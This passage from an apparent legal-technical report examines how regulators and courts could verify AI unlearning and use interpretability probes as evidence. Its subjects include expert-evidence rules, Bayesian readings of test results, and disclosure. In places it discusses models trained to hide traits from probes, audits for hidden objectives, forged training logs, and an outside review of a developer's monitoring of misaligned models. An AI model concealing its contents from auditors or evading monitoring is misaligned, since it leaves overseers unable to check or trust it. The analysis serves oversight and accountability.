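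A company can also pass the test by ruining its model. One approximate method trains the model to predict the unwanted documents badly while still training it on the others. In four of seven settings, its average score on the abstracts was close enough to chance to pass. But the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose at least twelvefold on documents they were supposed to retain. Gulati and Wunder therefore also required the change to affect mainly the deleted documents and to leave the model useful. None of the three unlearning methods they tried met all the requirements on the abstracts in any setting. The models were small and lightly fine-tuned, so the methods might do better elsewhere.

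An auditor who has the model from both before and after the deletion can learn much more. Gulati and Wunder measured how much harder each document became to predict, and could use this to rank the deleted documents above the retained ones almost perfectly, with AUCs above 0.99. But if only about one document in a hundred had been deleted, they project that between 37 and 79 per cent of the documents flagged by their two best detectors would be deleted ones. These false positives matter less to an auditor checking Mia's request, who already knows which documents to look at, than to someone who steals both versions and uses them to work out who asked for deletion.

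### Traces left in the activations

A model can also stop repeating deleted data while its activations still reveal which data the company deleted. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) tried to measure this in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They used several methods to make a model unlearn some of these authors. They then trained one probe on the original model's activations and another on the unlearned model's to predict whether a question belonged to the deleted set. By forcing the two probes to agree, they estimated how much of this information both models shared, which they call residual knowledge.

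They measured it in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds carries one bit. These are the results for a Llama model with eight billion parameters:

| Method | Information removed | Residual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (training the model to do badly on the deleted data) | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference (the same, plus training on the other data) | 0.35 | 0.32 |
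| NPO (treating the deleted answers as ones to avoid) | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO (a simpler variant of NPO) | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retraining without the data | not reported | 0.002 |

The near-zero result for retraining suggests that the probes were detecting the effects of training and not just the subject of each question. The audit also revealed residual knowledge that a test of outputs missed. In a Gemma model, NPO scored better than RMU on the standard output test, 0.73 against 0.56, but left three times as much residual knowledge. Models with more residual knowledge also tended to be easier to attack, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.71. In every comparison, the correlation was higher than for a membership test.

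The numbers are less reliable. Every method started from the same original model, so the amount removed plus the amount left over should be the same for each. The total is 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU. The ranking may well be right, but a regulator could not base a legal limit of, say, 0.1 bits on measurements this inconsistent.

RMU's good result may also be misleading, because RMU scrambles the activations that this audit reads and may leave the facts in the weights. Goel and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound and offer no certified guarantee. A high score is therefore good evidence that unlearning failed, but a model with a low score may still hold facts that these probes missed. The audit also requires access to the internals of both models, which a regulator could demand but Mia could not.

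### Evidence that a company builds into the model

In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) argue that developers should design unlearning so that it leaves evidence. They judge a method by how well it forgets the deleted data, how well it keeps everything else, whether it hides from outsiders what was deleted, and whether the developer can show that it treated the deleted data differently, which they call auditability. None of the eleven methods they tested on the TOFU benchmark did well on all four.

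Their measure of auditability compares the original and unlearned models on each answer:

G = average over the answer's tokens of [log p(original) − log p(unlearned)].

If the original model gives each token of Mia's address a probability of 0.9 and the unlearned model gives it 0.001, G is about 6.8. If both models give each token of Ben's address a probability of 0.9, G is 0. An auditor can see from this that the company changed the model's predictions for Mia's address but not for Ben's.

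Some methods leave no clear gap, so Tiwary and colleagues train the unlearned model further until G reaches about 6 for deleted data, which makes each token of that data roughly 400 times less likely. Outsiders could use a gap that large to work out what the company deleted. To hide the gap, the system has the original model write each answer and uses the unlearned model only to check it. If G is too high, the system rejects the draft and tries again with the rejected words blocked.

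When a tenth of the invented authors were deleted, this raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average score for keeping other knowledge from 0.63 to 0.96 and nearly eliminated the leak to outsiders. But on a benchmark of news articles, where the deleted and retained texts overlap more, the score for keeping other knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

The system has a basic flaw as a way to comply with Article 17, because the original model, with Mia's address in its weights, still writes every answer. The unlearned model has become part of an output filter, and the company trained in the gap between the two models to satisfy the audit. A regulator who accepted a large G as proof of erasure would be approving a product that still uses the data.

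The filter can also replace true statements with false ones. Hina Ameen, an invented author, teaches at the University of Karachi, but with the filter applied, the system answered that she is "not tied to any educational institution". If Ameen were real and had asked for erasure, she would have received a false claim about her career.

Tiwary and colleagues' broader claim, that even retraining from scratch cannot demonstrate unlearning to an external observer, deserves more attention than their system. They offer no experiment to support it, but the reasoning is easy to supply. An outsider who asks the retrained model for Mia's address won't get it. The same would happen if the company had installed a good filter, or if the old model had never memorised the address. Retraining removes the data, but the outsider still has to trust the company's word that it retrained the model.

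### Testing the model or checking the records

A company could instead prove deletion with a log of the retraining that contains the data used at each step and copies of the weights saved along the way. An auditor could rerun a random sample of the steps and check that they lead from one saved copy to the next. A company can also use cryptographic methods to show that it ran a particular computation.

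However, Tiwary and colleagues cite work by Anvith Thudi and colleagues showing that a company can forge its logs by rearranging the data. In a simplified example, one training step changes a weight by the average effect of three records. Their effects are 2, 4 and 6, and the 6 comes from Mia's record. Three other records with effects of 3, 4 and 5 have the same average. The company could list those three in its log instead and arrive at the same weight, so an auditor who reran the step would find nothing wrong.

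The different kinds of evidence support different conclusions:

| Evidence | What a regulator can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model outputs Mia's address when the prompt did not supply it | The model still holds her address | Nothing that matters for her request |
| Attacks on the finished model fail | Those attacks do not work | Whether better ones would |
| The old and new models treat Mia's data differently | Something changed how the model handles her data | Whether the weights still hold it |
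| The company used a certified procedure | Any remaining effect is below a stated limit | Whether the proof's assumptions hold and the company followed the procedure |
| Genuine records show retraining without Mia's documents | Those documents did not shape the new model | Whether her address was in other documents |

Genuine training records support the strongest conclusion about a particular document, and they work for models of any size. But the company writes them, so it could forge them. A regulator could make forgery harder by requiring the company to deposit a digital fingerprint of its dataset, in training order, before each training run. Records substituted afterwards would not match the fingerprint, so the company would have to plan any forgery before training began, when it would not yet know who would ask for deletion.

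## Interpretability findings as evidence in court

If a company challenges a regulator's claim about what its model contains, a court has to decide whether the technical evidence is good enough. No court appears to have published a ruling on whether a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature is acceptable evidence of what a model represents. The Munich court needed neither, because it inferred from the chatbot's answers that the model contained the lyrics. The trial over Apple's faceprints could produce the first such ruling if either side uses a probe to show what the 128 numbers measure.

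### How a US judge would screen a probe

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The side offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judging a method: whether it can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. A court can accept a method that does badly on one of these factors.

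Suppose Ben sues the lender from the earlier example, which rejected him and approved Carla, who has the same income. His expert trains a probe that correctly identifies every applicant's group from the lender's model. The lender's best objection is that this doesn't help the jury, because *Daubert* requires expert evidence to fit the disputed question. For example, the phases of the moon may help show whether a night was dark, but not whether somebody behaved irrationally that night. Ben has to show that the model used his group, so the results of changing only the group would fit his claim better than the probe's results.

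Lawyers will also argue about what the expert has tested. Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) notes that with AI evidence this could be the algorithm, the training data or the whole system. Similarly, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* notes that a feature may predict a property, allow somebody to steer it, or carry the model's own decision, and that each claim requires a different test. The survey treats the written description of a feature as a hypothesis, so an expert should be able to say which inputs would have proved it wrong.

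How an expert can measure the error rate depends on the claim. An expert who claims that a probe can tell which inputs mention reverse engineering can test it on new examples in the model at issue. For a claim that a model contains hidden knowledge or a hidden objective, each model is only one example, so the expert needs many models where the answer is already known. At present these are mostly models in which researchers planted the knowledge or objective, and a developer will object that its own model is different.

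The lack of standards is probably the weakest point of interpretability evidence. An expert has to choose a layer, a set of examples, a control and a threshold, and no official protocol specifies any of them. An expert who tries every layer and reports only the best result can present a chance result as a finding. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for guidelines developed through continuous collaborative review. Until they exist, an expert can partly compensate by writing down every choice before running the test and giving the other side the code.

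Researchers have published many papers about probes, but the reviewers of those papers never saw the lender's model. Drug and Device Law Blog argues that credible peer review of AI evidence requires access to the algorithm, the weights and the training data. General acceptance depends on how broadly the expert states the conclusion. Few researchers would dispute that a well-controlled probe shows that information is decodable, but many would dispute that an autoencoder's feature is a unit the model uses. The breadth of the conclusion matters more in the state courts of Illinois, New York and California, which make general acceptance the main test for new scientific techniques.

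Rulings on experts who used AI tools in their own analysis suggest how courts might treat interpretability findings. MagLaw's *AI Takes the Stand* describes mixed results, with courts excluding evidence when experts could not explain their methods or had not verified the output, as in the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency company Celsius. Experts who rely on a tool without understanding how it reaches its output risk exclusion, according to Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025). A linear probe is easy to explain because an expert can write its whole calculation on one line. A judge would probably admit a well-controlled probe as evidence that a model encodes something, but would probably exclude a single feature with an AI-written label if it were offered as proof of what the model "knows".

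### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers experts, but AI output can also reach a jury through a witness who knows nothing about how the system works. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. No federal rule squarely prevents this, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707, which would have applied Rule 702's reliability tests to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert.

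The responsible committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the draft, as its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The committee rewrote the text to cover "artificial intelligence" instead. The new version would require notice to the other side and, usually, an expert to explain how the system produced its result. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether it needs the rule, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are slowly moving toward shelving the project.

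Rule 707 would make little difference to Ben, whose expert has to satisfy Rule 702 anyway. It would matter if a regulator's technician ran an automated auditor, like the AI agent that searched models for hidden behaviours, and offered its report without an expert. Under the draft note, judges should reject most processes that nobody can explain, although validation studies showing a low error rate can make up for this. Judges should also consider whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can get access to the system.

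If a novelist asks a chatbot whether it has memorised her book and it says yes, the answer is nearly worthless as evidence, because chatbots often make false claims about themselves. If it recites a chapter, the jury can compare the text with the book without having to trust the chatbot. Bellin proposes extending the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand statements, to statements by AI. That would restrict the "yes" but probably not the chapter, because hearsay covers only statements offered to prove that what they assert is true.

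### Experts chosen by the court

American litigants usually hire their own experts, and the jury hears them disagree. In Germany and many other civil-law countries, the court normally appoints an expert, who must be impartial. It treats a report commissioned by one side as part of that side's argument. German civil courts have no juries to protect from bad science, so judges don't screen evidence in a separate step. Judges can decide they don't need an expert, as the Munich court did when Suno asked for one.

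A neutral expert would help in a dispute over a model's internals because the developer can usually pay for better experts than Ana or Ben can. But the choice of expert could decide the case, because a judge who appoints only one expert from a divided field may never hear the opposing view. Appointing two experts, or requiring a single expert to run tests proposed by both sides, would reduce this risk. American judges could do the same under Federal Rule 706, though they seldom appoint experts.

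### What a test result proves

Suppose a court accepts a test that catches 95 per cent of the models that contain X and wrongly flags 2 per cent of those that do not. X might be a song, a person's address or a hidden objective. Suppose also that 5 per cent of models contain it. Among 10,000 models, 500 contain X and the test flags 475 of them. It also flags 190 of the other 9,500. The chance that a flagged model contains X is therefore

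475 / (475 + 190) = 71 per cent.

In most American civil cases the claimant need only show that a fact is more likely than not, so a 71 per cent probability is enough. In a criminal case the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Courts avoid putting a number on that standard, but if a jury convicted on every positive result, 29 of every 100 developers it convicted would be innocent. The result would probably fall short in a German civil court too. In a 1970 ruling on a woman who claimed to be the Tsar's daughter Anastasia, Germany's Federal Court of Justice required enough certainty to silence doubt, though not to exclude it completely.

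The answer changes if the developer has trained the model to hide X. Suppose this cuts the detection rate to 30 per cent, and other evidence puts the chance that X is present at 50 per cent before the test. If the test finds nothing, the chance that X is present is still

0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 42 per cent.

With a false alarm rate of 2 per cent throughout, the main combinations are:

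| Chance of X before the test | Detection rate | Result | Chance of X after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Positive | 71% |
| 5% | 30% | Positive | 44% |
| 50% | 95% | Negative | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | Negative | 42% |

Concealment therefore weakens positive results as well as negative ones. In the second row, a claimant who would have won at 71 per cent now loses at 44 per cent.

The starting chance that a model contains a given song, before any test is run, matters as much as the test. Five per cent of all models may contain the song, but the share is much higher among models whose developers trained on it. If training records raise the starting chance to 29 per cent, a positive result from the original test raises it to 95 per cent. An expert who testifies only that the test is "95 per cent accurate" encourages the jury to ignore the starting chance.

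The error rates are estimates. If researchers tested 50 models without X and the test flagged one, the observed false alarm rate is 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be nearly 11 per cent. At that rate, the 71 per cent in the first row falls to about 32 per cent. A judge should therefore ask how many models the researchers used to measure the error rate.

### Burdens and presumptions

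The claimant normally has the burden of proof and loses without evidence about the model's internals. If the law puts the burden on the developer, as European data protection law does, the developer loses when nobody has tested the model.

Once there is a test result, shifting the burden of proof may not change the outcome. After the negative result above, the chance that X is present is 42 per cent. On the American civil standard, the developer wins whether the claimant has to prove presence or the developer has to prove absence, which is 58 per cent likely. Raising the standard makes more difference. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant, and a developer could hardly show that with a 42 per cent chance that the data was still there.

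A presumption can help a claimant who cannot inspect the model. A statute could, for example, require courts to presume that a model contains a document if the developer trained it on many copies of that document. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 301, a presumption in a civil case normally requires the other side to produce evidence but does not shift the burden of persuasion. The developer would have to run extraction tests and disclose the results, which it can do at far less expense than the claimant.

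The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for people harmed by defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, so it would not help GEMA with its lyrics, but legislators could copy the presumption.

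Courts can also treat concealment as evidence. Suppose the claimant proves that the developer trained its model to defeat the test, and that developers whose models contain X are four times as likely to do this as other developers. The probability that the model contains X, which was 42 per cent after the negative result, then rises to 74 per cent, provided the starting chance of 50 per cent did not already take this training into account. A developer that hides the contents of its model could therefore lose because it hid them, if the concealment can be proved.

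### Access to weights, data and trade secrets

What a party needs from the developer depends on what it has to prove:

| Claim | Access needed |
|---|---|
| The model outputs Ana's address | Ordinary queries, preferably with web search and filters switched off |
| The model will reproduce a passage with a given probability | The probabilities it assigns to each token |
| The model encodes Ben's group | Weights or activations for the exact version that assessed him |
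| The model uses Ben's group | The ability to change inputs, or activations if no input can be changed cleanly |
| The company removed Ana's data | Both versions of the model, and the training records |

A claimant with complete training records may not need to inspect the weights, and a developer that refuses to share its weights could run the claimant's tests itself. The claimant would then need assurance that the company tested the right model, such as a digital fingerprint of the weights and an observer at the tests. A claimant also has to act quickly, because companies replace their models every few months and a probe of the new version may prove nothing about the old one. An early order to preserve the old version may therefore be more useful than an order to hand over the current one.

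Trade secrecy doesn't usually prevent disclosure in American civil cases. A judge can restrict the material to outside lawyers and experts, who might examine the weights on an isolated computer at the developer's office. The judge also has to weigh the cost of the hardware needed to run a very large model. The judge could instead order the developer to hand over the model's activations on 10,000 agreed inputs, which would often be enough to train a probe and would reveal much less than the weights.

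In an outside audit, by contrast, the reviewer sees evidence that the public cannot. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, argues that expected harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the unredacted version for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

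Readers of the review therefore have to trust METR on that point. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. In response to the company's feedback, METR made only minor wording changes and clarifications, along with some changes to methodology. METR relied entirely on Anthropic's report and did not examine the models.

A later METR assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on far more internal evidence, but the public saw less of it. The evaluators report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the company's July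 models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

Opposing experts should see evidence that has several plausible readings. In federal civil cases, the side that hires an expert must disclose the facts and data that the expert considered. METR could not simply testify that it had seen convincing secret evidence. The other side's experts would be entitled to examine that evidence, even if a protective order kept it from the public. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes. By contrast, a company that defies a court's disclosure order risks penalties, including losing the case.

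### Can "representation of X" give fair notice?

A developer could also challenge the law itself as too vague. The US Constitution requires laws to give people fair notice of what they prohibit, and courts may strike down a law that doesn't. If a statute banned "any representation of race" in a hiring model, a competent expert using a linear probe and another using a nonlinear probe could reach opposite conclusions, as with the edited X-ray embeddings. The developer could not have known before releasing the model which expert the regulator would believe.

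WLF (2026), a pro-business legal foundation, raised a similar objection in a comment on the first draft of Rule 707. It called "machine-generated" a "vast and vague term" that would literally cover a computer printout. The committee later replaced the term with "artificial intelligence", using a definition from a 2020 Act of Congress.

Courts are stricter about vagueness in criminal laws than in business regulations, partly because companies can ask a regulator what a rule means. But in *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court cancelled the company's fine even though it accepted the environmental agency's reading of its rules on disposing of toxic chemicals, because the rules had not made that reading clear. A regulator that announced a new test for "representation" after a model's release would probably face the same argument.

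Lawmakers usually address disputes over measurement by specifying how to measure the thing they regulate. Drink-driving laws once set limits for alcohol in the blood, but police usually measured it in the breath, and defendants disputed the conversion. California then added a separate limit for breath, in grams of alcohol per 210 litres. In *People v. Bransford* (1994), the state's highest court held that drivers charged under that limit could no longer dispute the conversion. Legislators can also leave the details to a technical body. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

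A statute could define a model as representing X if an accredited laboratory, using a published method on a stated version of the model, can recover X at more than a stated rate. Experts could still disagree about whether this is the best definition of "representation", but the developer would know what test it had to pass. To be fair to developers, the law should not penalize those who passed the test in force at release if researchers later find a better one, but it should still let the regulator order changes.

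The comparison with breath tests has limits. Scientists agreed on what alcohol is and could check breath readings against blood samples. Researchers disagree about what a representation is, and for most commercial models they have no independent measurement to check a probe's readings against. Unlike a driver taking a breath test, a developer can also train a model to hide a trait from a published probe. The laboratory would therefore have to keep some test inputs secret and try new kinds of attack, which makes the result harder to predict. A legislature can still publish what must be recoverable, by whom and with how much effort, and keep only the specific test questions secret.
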